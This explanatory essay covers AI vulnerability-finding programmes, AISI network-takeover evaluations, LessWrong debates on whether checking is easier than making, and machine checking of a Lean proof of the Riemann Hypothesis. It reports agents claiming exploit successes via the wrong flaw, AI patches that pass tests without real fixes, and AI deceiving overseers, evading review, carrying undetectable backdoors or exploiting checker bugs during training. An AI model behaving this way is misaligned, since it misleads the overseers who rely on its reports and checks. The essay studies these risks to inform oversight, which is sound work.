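DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams competed to build systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. In the final, seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours on real open-source software in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models.

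The scoring made teams prove their claims. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK* that a system earned up to two points for an input that made a program fail and up to six for a working patch (a change to the code that repairs a flaw). Both lost half their value as time ran out. Inaccurate submissions also reduced a team's score for the challenge, by 6% if half of its submissions were right and by 13% if only 40% were.

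Together the teams found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counts 18 of these, with patches for 11, while Zhang and colleagues count 25, with patches for 12.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that this is the cost per success, where a success could be a demonstrated flaw, a patch, a correct verdict on a bug report, or a correct grouping of these. Several teams could succeed on the same flaw. Total spending, including the work on patches, was $359,000, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws, planted and real, that DARPA counted.

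Zhang and colleagues found that an ordinary fuzzer, without advanced AI, could detect 34 of the 63 planted flaws under laboratory conditions. The competing systems found 22 that the fuzzer missed, which Zhang and colleagues mostly credit to language models. Some of these researchers are from Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team.

Patches were harder to check. Zhang and colleagues gave two AI coding agents an input that triggered each flaw and asked for repairs. The researchers tested whether each patched program could still be built, whether the input still caused a failure, and whether the program passed its usual tests. Two people then reviewed the patches that had passed and rejected 20 of 53 from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other. Some patches stopped an endless loop by limiting the number of repetitions, without fixing the cause. Others stopped the failure but changed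 what the program did in ways that no test covered.

Using the language models for this experiment cost $341, and reviewing the patches took two person-weeks. The review took this long because confirming that a patch works means showing that no other input triggers the same flaw and that nothing else has broken. *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) discusses another study of AI-written patches with a similar failure rate.

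### Thousands of findings in 2026

The models in the competition were from 2025 or earlier. On 4 November 2026, OpenAI described a much larger search in *A thousand fewer paths to root*. OpenAI's agents searched the Linux kernel for flaws that would let an ordinary user take full control of a machine.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that AI agents produced 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours. Other agents tried to trigger each one on isolated machines and succeeded with 1,724 in 30 hours. The remaining 584 may have been false alarms, or real flaws that the agents couldn't trigger. Further agents turned the most promising flaws into 1,169 working demonstrations of full control. OpenAI then grouped those with the same cause, which left 948 distinct flaws. The run cost about $1.2 million in model use, or $1,280 per distinct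 flaw.

Even a working demonstration can support a false claim. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successes, but human reviewers found that 20 had used a different flaw from the assigned one. Those 20 demonstrations proved that the machine could be attacked, but not that the agents had identified the right cause. Patching the assigned flaw would have left the machine open to attack. OpenAI then added an independent check that each demonstration used the assigned flaw.

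Anthropic has a similar programme, Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers access to its models. By May 2026, its model Claude Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, assessed 1,752 of the 6,202. Anthropic says 1,587 of these (90.6%) were real and 1,094 deserved a high or critical rating.

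Repairs were much slower. Openwall (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures, which show that by 22 May it had disclosed 1,596 flaws to the software's maintainers and knew of 97 patches. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) calls the low number of patches suspicious and objects that Anthropic refused to release details. Anthropic has a reason to withhold some details, even though outsiders must then take much of its claim on trust, because a demonstration that would convince them could also help attackers until users have installed a repair.

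By 2 November the programme had identified 37,966 possible flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reports an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. Anthropic's public register had 7,349 entries, of which 1,654 were duplicates and 419 had been withdrawn. Of the remaining 5,276, only 217 were marked as fixed. That number may be too low, since maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it.

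Anthropic says it doesn't have enough people to validate the findings. An earlier VulnCheck analysis found that only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer after five months.

### The cost of false reports

If a report of a software flaw includes a working demonstration, the recipient can run it to check the claim. Otherwise, the recipient has to study the code to find out whether the flaw exists. A language model can write a few convincing paragraphs about a nonexistent flaw in a minute. If checking each report takes two hours, a volunteer with ten hours a week can check five and do nothing else.

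Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he had analysed 34 by early November and found that 19 (56%) were not vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity. This false-report rate isn't directly comparable with the 9.4% among the findings that reviewers assessed in May, because those came from many projects and the model had rated them as severe.

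Another possible explanation is that curl has fewer flaws left to find. Suppose a model flags 90% of flawed functions and 1% of sound ones. In a program where 100 of 1,000 functions have flaws, it flags about 90 flawed functions and 9 sound ones, so 91% of its reports are right. If only 5 of the 1,000 have flaws, it flags four or five flawed functions and about ten sound ones, so 31% of its reports are right. A model that is very useful for neglected software can therefore be mostly a nuisance for software that people have already checked carefully.

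The curl project stopped taking security reports in July 2026 so that its maintainers could rest, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software*. It started again on 3 August. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, relays a broader warning that AI coding tools are creating more review work for projects that often lack reliable funding.

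Some programmes do more of the checking before they contact maintainers. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Centrum.cz puts the number of raw findings at 9,791 and says each report included a proposed fix. In Patch the Planet, a joint programme of OpenAI and Trail of Bits, engineers reproduce the evidence, remove duplicates and help write patches. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) says that without this help, maintainers have to separate real flaws from "plausible-sounding false positives", and OpenAI agrees that its models produce many of these.

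| Programme | Flaws reported to maintainers | Known repairs | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing, to 2 November | 5,083 | 217 | 4% |
| Patch the Planet, to 24 August | 2,055 | 472 | 23% |
| GitHub and Microsoft pilot, to 15 November | 99 | 55 | 56% |

The Patch the Planet figures are from Trail of Bits. The three programmes worked with different projects for different lengths of time, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference is due to checking. It is consistent with the complaint that maintainers lack time more than they lack reports. Sending more findings won't help much until somebody pays for people to check them and fix the flaws.

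Requiring a demonstration would discourage careless reports, because the sender would have to do some of the work. It would also exclude some real flaws that are easy to see in the code but difficult to trigger. Maintainers would still have to decide whether a demonstrated failure matters. For example, a program that crashes when its owner gives it a damaged settings file has a bug, but perhaps not a security problem.

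### Does cheaper search favour attackers or defenders?

Defenders can run the same search as attackers, and they can do it before releasing the software. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws that are equally hard to find, and finding one costs $1,280 on average. If the defenders repair 948, an attacker has to spend an average of about $25,000 to find one of the remaining 52. The repairs make finding a flaw about 19 times as expensive, though the program still isn't secure. In practice, the remaining flaws would probably be harder to find than the ones already repaired. However, OpenAI reports that stronger models find more flaws, so future models may find some that today's searches miss.

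Attackers may already have had years to search old software for flaws. IT Brew's *PHP vulnerability shows need for open-source maintenance* describes how OpenAI and other researchers found a serious flaw that had been in PHP, a language used to run many websites, since 2014. Joseph Perry, a security practitioner, told IT Brew that obstacles of time and complexity now come down to the cost of computing. This applies to both attackers and defenders, but an attacker has to do almost nothing beyond finding the flaw, while a defender still has to write a patch, test it and get people to install it.

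Publishing a patch can make things worse for users who haven't installed it, because attackers can use the patch to find the flaw. For example, users who take 30 days to update are safe if attackers need 60 days to turn the patch into an attack, but they are exposed for 29 days if an AI agent can do it in one. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports a similar argument by Anil Madhavapeddy, who says that agents can work from public clues even before a flaw is officially announced, so projects need to release fixes faster.

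*Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses flaws that developers have repaired in a project's main code but not in a version that people use. Searching for these flaws used to be very hard and is now easy, for attackers as well as defenders.

Easier searches for flaws therefore seem most useful to defenders who control both the code and its installation, such as a company that runs its own online service. Attackers probably gain more against devices that nobody updates and projects whose volunteers are months behind on repairs. The repair figures from 2026 suggest that much open-source software is closer to the second situation, at least for now.

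Defenders can also reduce risk without finding every flaw. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports Anthropic's argument that finding individual flaws never guarantees security, while removing unnecessary access to code reduces the risk from all the unknown flaws in it. In OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, strangers could reach 4,500 lines of code for an experimental feature before the program checked whether the feature was on. After Anthropic reported this, OpenSSH's developers put about 20% of the code out of reach of anyone who hadn't logged in.

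### Attacking a whole network

Finding a flaw in a private copy of a program is only part of breaking into someone else's network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network in which a full takeover has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps.

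In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With so few attempts, a difference this large would occur by chance about 37% of the time even if the two versions were equally capable. But the newer version also completed a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, so it probably was better.

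AISI gave the models access to the network at the start. The network had no active defenders, and setting off alerts carried no penalty. The results therefore show what an agent can do against a small, poorly defended network if it can fail any number of times.

Active defenders would partly reverse the asymmetry, because they need to act on only one alarm to catch an intruder who is trying to stay hidden. If each of 32 steps had an independent 5% chance of setting off an alarm, the defenders would catch the intruder about 81% of the time. People who monitor an AI agent for forbidden actions have the same advantage, but only if they investigate the alarms. If most alarms are false, these people have the same problem as the maintainers of curl.

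## Programs and refrigerators: when making is easier than checking

A programmer can often write a simple program that works with less effort than a reviewer would need to show that a stranger's program works. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gave an extreme example in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The task is to write a program that halts, or eventually stops. A single line that prints "hello" is enough, but no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it halts.

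Wentworth used the example to dispute the saying that verification is easier than generation. He thinks people get this idea from P versus NP, which only concerns problems whose solutions are easy to check.

### Why no procedure decides halting

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can always predict correctly whether a program halts. Scientific American's *Why is Turing's halting problem unsolvable?* explains that the proof assumes such a procedure exists and derives a contradiction. In a common version, the procedure is called H, and someone writes a program D that runs H on D itself and then does the opposite of what H predicts. If H predicts that D halts, D goes into an endless loop. If H predicts that D runs forever, D stops. H is wrong in both cases, so it can't exist.

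Anyone can confirm that a halting program halts by running it, but nobody knows in advance how long to wait. One idealised computer with only six internal states halts after a number of steps larger than a tower of fifteen 10s (10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, and so on). Nobody could run it for that long, so researchers had to analyse its behaviour to learn that it halts.

### Asking for another program

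A commenter under the post replied that a customer who wants a halting program doesn't have to judge every program. The commenter compared the task to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Deciding whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies would take very precise instruments, but the customer can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, if someone delivers a program that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and stops when it finds one, the customer can send it back and ask for another.

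Other commenters argued that overseers only have to judge particular outputs, such as one plan or one neural network. Turing's theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but it doesn't identify any one program that people can never understand.

The theorem does imply, though, that any overseer with a reliable checking procedure will reject some program that halts. Suppose the overseer's procedure, C, always finishes and never approves a program that runs forever. Let D be the same program as before, with C in place of H, so that D loops forever if C approves it and halts otherwise. C can't approve D, because D would then run forever. So C rejects D, and D halts. Anyone who knows that C is reliable can work out that D halts, even though C can't confirm it. The overseer could add D to a list of approved programs, but the same construction would then produce another halting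 program that the improved procedure rejects.

Wentworth's example therefore still refutes the general saying. It is a much weaker argument against oversight, because an overseer who rejects D loses almost nothing when a program that prints "hello" also halts and anyone can see that it does.

One commenter noticed that the post uses "generate" in two senses. In the NP case it means solving a problem that somebody else has set, while in the halting example it means writing a program that halts. Both senses matter for oversight. An agent that looks for a delivery route is solving a given problem, but an agent that writes software and announces that it is secure has chosen both the software and the claim, like the author of a halting program.

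Sending work back is also less safe if the maker wants to deceive the overseer. Suppose each harmful program has a 1% chance of getting past review. If the overseer asks for another each time it catches one, the chance that at least one gets through is 63% after 100 harmful programs. The overseer should therefore stop asking after a set number of rejections, as a bank blocks a card after several wrong PINs.

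The commenter who proposed asking again said that a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough for delegation, even if some goes undetected. Someone who commits many frauds will probably get caught eventually. This is a good defence when a single fraud does limited damage and getting caught ends the scheme, but it doesn't help if the first fraud is catastrophic.

Overseers can also get help finding problems. AI researcher Jan Leike argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that when a language model points out a possible bug, checking whether it is real is much easier than finding it. One commenter who had looked at entries in the Underhanded C Contest, where programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves, reported that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once somebody pointed them out. This is encouraging, but people wrote those tricks for a contest whose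 judges have a reason to prefer tricks they can explain. Another commenter objected that an overseer could fix every problem an AI reports and still have no reason to believe the AI when it says everything is fine.

### How the maker gets ahead of the checker

A maker can choose to work within a family of objects that all have the desired property. For example, a program with no loops and no functions that call themselves must halt, because the computer goes through each line at most once. A programmer needs to know only this rule to write a program that halts, but a checker who must handle any program can't rely on it.

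This advantage disappears if the checker can recognise the family. Looking for loops is easy, so a customer who accepts only loop-free programs can check them quickly.

The maker can also have information that the checker lacks. Someone who multiplies the primes 1,009 and 9,973 knows immediately that the result, 10,062,757, is the product of exactly two primes. A checker who sees only the result has to look for its factors, like an eavesdropper trying to break an RSA key. The number 10,681,031 looks similar but is the product of three primes (211, 223 and 227).

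With 309-digit primes, the maker can still finish in seconds on a laptop. About one in 355 odd numbers of that length is prime, so finding two takes about 710 quick tests. But the checker has to tell whether the product has two prime factors or three. Nobody has published a fast way to do that without finding the factors, and finding them would take about a trillion GPU-years.

The maker's advantage here comes from random choices. A commenter on Wentworth's post observed that if the maker used a quick method with no randomness, a checker who knew the method could rerun it and compare the results. If the maker used N random bits, the checker might have to try 2ᴺ possibilities. The maker's record of those bits would work as a certificate.

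Trained models can also be easier to make than to check. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can contain a hidden defect that no efficient test detects.

### Can you tell a good refrigerator from a bad one?

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth says that if he thoroughly investigated a random object in his house, such as his refrigerator, keyboard or desk, he would usually find faults that he hadn't noticed but would have paid to avoid. Since buyers don't notice these faults, companies have little reason to fix them.

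Suppose a refrigerator's poor insulation costs its owner $300 in electricity over its lifetime, and fixing it would add $40 to the price. If buyers can see only the price, the company that leaves the insulation as it is has a $40 advantage.

Wentworth thinks this is his main disagreement with Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center. He says Christiano thinks that checking solutions is generally easy, and that Christiano therefore expects people can delegate much of the work of making AI safe to AI systems. Wentworth expects the delegated work to have the same kind of unnoticed faults as his household goods.

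Several commenters said that this misrepresents Christiano. One, who claimed to share his view, distinguished "verification is easier than generation" from "verification is easy" and defended only the first. Hidden faults in a refrigerator count against that claim only if building a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing the faults. Another commenter could tell that a water bottle was watertight and a pepper grinder ground pepper, without knowing how to make either.

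Both claims can be true of the same refrigerator. If a thorough investigation takes 40 hours and designing a refrigerator takes a team several years, checking is far easier than making, but hardly any buyer will spend 40 hours on it. Wentworth replied, about chairs, that some important properties aren't easy to check. A buyer can sit in a chair and find it comfortable, then get a sore neck months later without connecting it to the chair.

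Wentworth and Christiano had earlier tested a case of this kind. In *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds*, Wentworth complained about a portable air conditioner with a single hose, a design that blows room air out of the window and so draws warm air in from outside. The machine still averaged 4.7 out of 5 on Amazon, with only four one-star reviews out of 104. In *Preregistration* (2022), Wentworth set out in advance how he would compare the machine's performance with one hose and with two. He gave about an 80% chance that a second hose would increase the temperature difference between the room and the outdoors by more than 50%. Christiano expected an increase of 33–43%.

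*Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* reports that the second hose helped much less than either of them had expected, by the measure Wentworth had chosen. But he concluded that this measure had mostly failed to capture what he wanted to know. The room was 2.6°F cooler with one hose and 5.1°F cooler with two than it was with the machine off. He warned readers to be suspicious of this comparison because he hadn't planned it in advance.

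The episode gives some support to Wentworth's claim that buyers miss important faults, since a hose costs about $20 and few reviewers seem to have minded the lack of a second one. It also shows that even a careful buyer with a thermometer can choose the wrong test. But Wentworth could run his test at home, where he couldn't have built an air conditioner. Customers also had reasons to like the machine, which was easy to move and set up.

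One laboratory can test products on behalf of all their buyers. Jakab's *Test Bench 1.0* describes how the review site RTINGS measures the cooling, energy efficiency and effect on humidity of air conditioners. RTINGS found that models with variable-speed compressors suit a much wider range of rooms than fixed-speed models. Few buyers would discover this on their own.

### Can funders tell good research from bad?

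Research funders have a similar problem and often wait longer for the answer. Wentworth's example is a paper claiming that a certain protein affects inflammation after skull surgery. A reader can look for suspicious statistics or invented data, but one paper doesn't contain enough information to show that its result is correct.

A commenter listed technologies whose faults emerged only after people had developed and sold them, including zeppelins and hydrogenated vegetable oil. Procter & Gamble started selling a cooking fat made from hydrogenated oil in 1911. The US Food and Drug Administration did not decide until 2015 that partially hydrogenated oils were no longer generally recognised as safe.

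Even when a product clearly fails, it may be hard to tell whose work was bad. Wentworth describes a product that works only if all 100 workers do their jobs correctly. Suppose each worker independently has a 99% chance of doing so. If the product fails, the probability that a particular worker made a mistake rises only from 1% to about 1.6%. If the product works, everyone did their job correctly, so success is much more informative than failure in this case.

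On the other side, many people can recognise a good paper in their field without being able to write one. Some research can also be checked quickly. Another commenter suggested delegating programming tasks that come with tests, and mathematical problems whose proofs people can check. That would work for the parts of AI safety that take these forms, but the commenter's hope that much of the problem resembles proving the Riemann hypothesis is only a guess. An engineer with 45 years of experience replied that his designs hardly ever behaved as expected in the real world.

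Wentworth argues that a single property can be enough to prevent delegation if people's survival depends on it and they can't check it. One of his examples is whether an AI system is strategically deceiving its overseers. A critic replied that strategic deception covers many behaviours, some of them detectable, and that developers who detect the simpler ones can change how they train the system. How much this helps depends on whether the undetected deceptions resemble the detected ones. The refrigerator example is of little use in judging that, because manufacturers profit from faults that buyers overlook but seldom design those faults to escape inspection.

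### Complexity classes and choices without a stated test

When someone asked whether AI would have to solve problems outside NP, Wentworth answered that most real-world problems are outside NP. He said he couldn't write down a test that a refrigerator passes exactly when it's the best one for him by his own long-term values.

A commenter objected that this confuses two meanings of "problem". Counting the solutions of a SAT formula is probably outside NP, but it can be done slowly by trying every assignment and counting the ones that work. Nobody has stated choosing a refrigerator as a computational problem, so it isn't outside NP in this sense. If the buyer could write down a quickly computable score for each refrigerator, the choice would be easy, because a computer could score every model on sale and pick the one with the highest score.

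The objection is right, so the refrigerator can't be a counterexample to any theorem about NP, but the buyer still has the same problem. A faster computer can eventually count the solutions of a formula, but a buyer who can't say what makes a refrigerator good can't give it a test to run, even if P = NP. An AI system that searched for the refrigerator most likely to please the buyer in the shop would find one, but the buyer might still regret the purchase.

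### Results that nobody can confirm

Where a reverse gap holds, an agent can produce a result that other people, and perhaps the agent itself, cannot confirm. For example, an agent that makes occasional mistakes might happen to write a long program without any. It would not know that the program was flawless, and it might have no practical way to find out.

Coin tosses provide a provable example of making being easier than checking. Suppose someone tosses a coin a million times and writes down the results as a string of 0s and 1s. Fewer than one string in a million can be printed by a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. So the person has almost certainly made a string that no much shorter program can print. But Gregory Chaitin proved that any consistent set of axioms has a limit such that it can't prove any particular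 string needs a program longer than that. For the usual axioms of mathematics, the limit is far below a million bits, so the only evidence that the string has no much shorter program is that it came from coin tosses.

Sometimes the maker deliberately destroys the evidence. RSA Laboratories said that it destroyed the hard drive of the laptop that generated its 2,048-bit challenge number, so that nobody would know the factors. After that, the company could only trust its own procedure that the number was a product of two primes.

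Effective power measures what an agent achieves, whether or not anyone can confirm it. Overseers may therefore underestimate an agent if they count only the results they have confirmed, or overestimate it if they also believe its claims about results they haven't confirmed.

### Making the maker supply a certificate

A customer can make checking easier by requiring the maker to supply a certificate, which is a checkable explanation of why the work has the desired property. For a program that halts, a suitable certificate is a whole number that never goes below zero and gets smaller on each pass through the program's loop. Euclid's method for finding the largest common divisor of two numbers repeatedly replaces the pair (a, b) with b and the remainder when a is divided by b. Starting from (48, 18), it produces (18, 12), (12, 6) and (6, 0), then stops. The second number gets smaller at every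 step and never goes below zero, so the method halts for every starting pair.

This requirement excludes some programs that work. One such program halves a number if it's even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1, until it reaches 1. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. It has halted for every starting number anyone has tried, but nobody has proved that it always does, so a customer who insists on a certificate has to reject it.

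Some true claims have no proof. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* explains that if every true claim about halting had a proof from some fixed axioms, a computer could decide whether any program halts by listing all the proofs until it found one that settled the matter. Turing showed that no computer can do this for every program. If a program halts, a record of its run proves it, so the true claims without proofs are about programs that run forever. This matters for software that is meant to keep running, such as a web server.

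Even very simple programs can lack a particular kind of certificate. The usual certificate for a loop is an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and after each pass. *Inadequacy of Computable Loop Invariants* constructs a program with one loop and three variables that never finishes if all three start at zero. Any invariant that proves this is too complicated for any computer to decide, for every combination of values, whether it holds.

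Having the maker supply the explanation does save the checker some work. In *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato show that finding correct statements about a program is harder than checking statements that somebody else supplies. But they also prove a version of Rice's theorem, which generalises Turing's result, for both tasks, so no checker can handle every program and every statement.

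Often nobody needs the excluded solutions. Many websites let users write comments in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, because it's hard to tell harmless HTML (the full language of web pages) from harmful HTML. Users lose some harmless features, such as interactive charts. An overseer can also make any program halt by adding a timer that stops it after a trillion steps, though the program may then stop before it has an answer.

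The loss is greater when the best solutions lack certificates. Suppose an agent can produce 1,000 designs whose quality is random, uniform between 0 and 1. The best of them averages 0.999. If only ten have certificates, and having one is unrelated to quality, the best certified design averages about 0.91. If only one has a certificate, the average is 0.5. Christiano has described an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. People can build it anyway and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up much of what the AI could do for them.

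A maker may also have reason to keep the certificate secret. Handing over one of the primes proves that a number is the product of two primes, but it also gives away the key. In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed that, if secure encryption exists, a maker can convince a checker of any claim that has an NP certificate without revealing the certificate.

None of these methods would let Wentworth be sure that he had the best refrigerator for him. He imagines an AI giving him a mathematical proof that a particular refrigerator is best. He could check each deduction, but the proof would have to start from assumptions about his values, and he says he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether those assumptions are correct.

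## A 17-million-line proof: machine checking of work no person can read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released what he said was a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. Unlike the proof Wentworth imagined about his refrigerator, it is far too long for a person to read. It has 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. At a minute per line and 2,000 hours a year, reading it would take about 145 years. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library declared the proof correct the next day.

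### The hypothesis and the argument

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …, extended to complex numbers s for which this sum has no finite value. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

The zeros determine how irregularly the primes are spread out. A standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers and is off by only 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026). If the hypothesis is true, that error can't exceed about 1.1 million, and a similar limit applies for numbers too large for anyone to count the primes below them.

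Alpöge worked on the problem with an internal version of Claude from 6 October to 16 November. They adapted a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting. To bound how many points satisfy a certain equation, Stepanov built a polynomial with a repeated zero at each of them. A nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repetitions, so if each point counts m times, there are at most d/m points.

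Repeated zeros come from calculus, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge's substitute is a chain of transformations called theta lifts, and he says Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He also wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports a footnote in which he admits he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his account of them "might make zero sense".

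He did not release a conventional paper, and said that a written version had come to more than 250,000 pages. Three days later he said the page count was a joke. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes him as adding, "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles."

### How Lean checks a proof

Many programming languages check that a value has the right type, for example that it is a number and not text. In Lean, a mathematical statement is also a type, and a proof of it is a value of that type. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, introduced the language in a 2025 talk with the definition of an odd number, which is a good example here too.

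1. The definition is that a whole number n is odd if there is a whole number k with n = 2k + 1.
2. The theorem statement is "7 is odd". By the definition, this means that there is a k with 7 = 2k + 1.
3. The proof is an object called a proof term. Here it is a pair, made up of the number 3 and a proof that 7 = 2 × 3 + 1.
4. A small program called the kernel checks the pair. It computes 2 × 3 + 1, gets 7, and accepts. If the pair contained 4 instead of 3, the kernel would get 9 and reject it.

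A proof of an "if … then" statement is a function. To prove "if n is odd, then n + 2 is odd", the function takes a proof that n is odd, which consists of a number k and a proof that n = 2k + 1. It returns k + 1 and a proof that n + 2 = 2(k + 1) + 1. Applying it to the proof for 7 gives a proof for 9. The kernel checks that every function in a proof receives input of the right type and returns output of its declared type. Later proofs can then use the theorem without repeating its proof.

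The kernel contains a fixed set of rules and no number theory. It checks a proof term the same way however the term was found. Mathematicians usually write short commands that search for parts of the term, and a language model can write the commands or the term itself. The kernel rejects any term that doesn't prove the statement, however many mistakes the mathematician or model makes. As *The Mathematician at the Wall* explains, a program can always decide whether a text is a valid proof, but in most of mathematics no program can decide for every statement whether it has a proof.

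Even within Lean, checking a finished proof term can be much faster than building it. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that compiling Alpöge's files, which includes running their search commands, takes 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine. Andrew Sutherland of MIT exported the finished terms to a single file and ran two independent checkers on it. One, nanoda, accepted the proof in about 28 minutes, and the other, con-leche, took just over three minutes. The machines may have differed, so the exact ratio doesn't mean much.

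### What the checks covered, and what they left to trust

The Lean Focused Research Organisation, a non-profit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's mathematical library, published a joint statement on 21 November. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they had "full confidence" in the proof and certified both the theorem's statement and its proof as correct.

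A Lean file can run code while it compiles, so a malicious file might tamper with its own check. The checkers therefore worked on the exported file, which can't run anything. Dozens of people also compiled the library separately and got the same export, as TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho* reports. A proof could also assume what it is supposed to prove. Sutherland looked for such assumptions and found only Lean's three standard axioms.

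The kernel could have a bug. Lean has had bugs, and *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, explains that people have written versions of the kernel in several programming languages because different versions are unlikely to share a bug. Suppose each of three kernels has a 1% chance of wrongly accepting a particular bad proof. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three accept it is one in a million. But if there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance that their programmers all misunderstood the same rule, the chance that all three accept the proof rises to about one in a thousand, and a fourth kernel would hardly reduce it.

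Kernel bugs are also more worrying when an AI system writes the proofs. If developers reward a system whenever a kernel accepts its proof, and a bug is easier to find than a real proof, training will favour using the bug. It helps that con-leche and another checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. Users still have to trust the compiler and the hardware. They also have to trust that Lean's axioms don't contradict each other, which nobody can prove from those axioms alone.

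After all this, a logical error in the proof is very unlikely. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* goes further and says the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs. But a result like this can also fail if the theorem in the file isn't the Riemann Hypothesis.

### The specification gap

The specification gap is the difference between what a check tests and what the person relying on it wants to know. A kernel tests whether a formal statement follows from the axioms, but a person has to confirm that the statement means what everyone thinks it means. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* warns that a mistake at this step causes no visible failure and produces "a theorem that is true and off target".

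Formal definitions can differ from ordinary ones in surprising ways. In Lean, 1/0 equals 0, because division has to return something for every input. The zeta function has no finite value at s = 1, but Lean's library, Mathlib, has to give it one there too. The formal version of the Riemann Hypothesis therefore excludes that point. In ordinary notation, it is:

for every complex s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.

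To know what Alpöge's files prove, a person has to read this sentence and the definitions it uses, such as those of complex numbers and ζ. They don't have to trust any definition that appears only in the 17 million lines of proof. If Claude had defined theta lifts wrongly, its theorems about theta lifts would be about something else, but the last step would still have to reach the statement above, and the kernel would reject that step if the statement didn't follow.

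It also helps that other people wrote the statement first. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis the year before anyone had a proof to fit to it. Sutherland also checked whether he could use Alpöge's theorem to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This is a good test of a specification, since a wrong one would probably have the wrong consequences.

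The claimed proof that VP ≠ VNP depends on more definitions. Its formal statement must define arithmetic circuits, their size, and what it means for that size to grow polynomially. Suppose someone forgot to allow negative numbers in the circuits. Mark Jerrum and Marc Snir proved in 1982 that circuits without subtraction or negative numbers need exponential size to compute the permanent. Every kernel would accept a correct proof of that theorem, but it wouldn't settle Valiant's conjecture, because negative numbers might make a much smaller circuit possible.

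There is no evidence that Anthropic made this mistake, but its documentation acknowledges the gap, according to NDTV. Lean checks whether the proof establishes the statements in the formal files, which doesn't automatically show that those statements capture everything the paper claims. Anthropic also had nanoda check the proof, which guards against a bug in Lean's kernel but not against a wrong definition.

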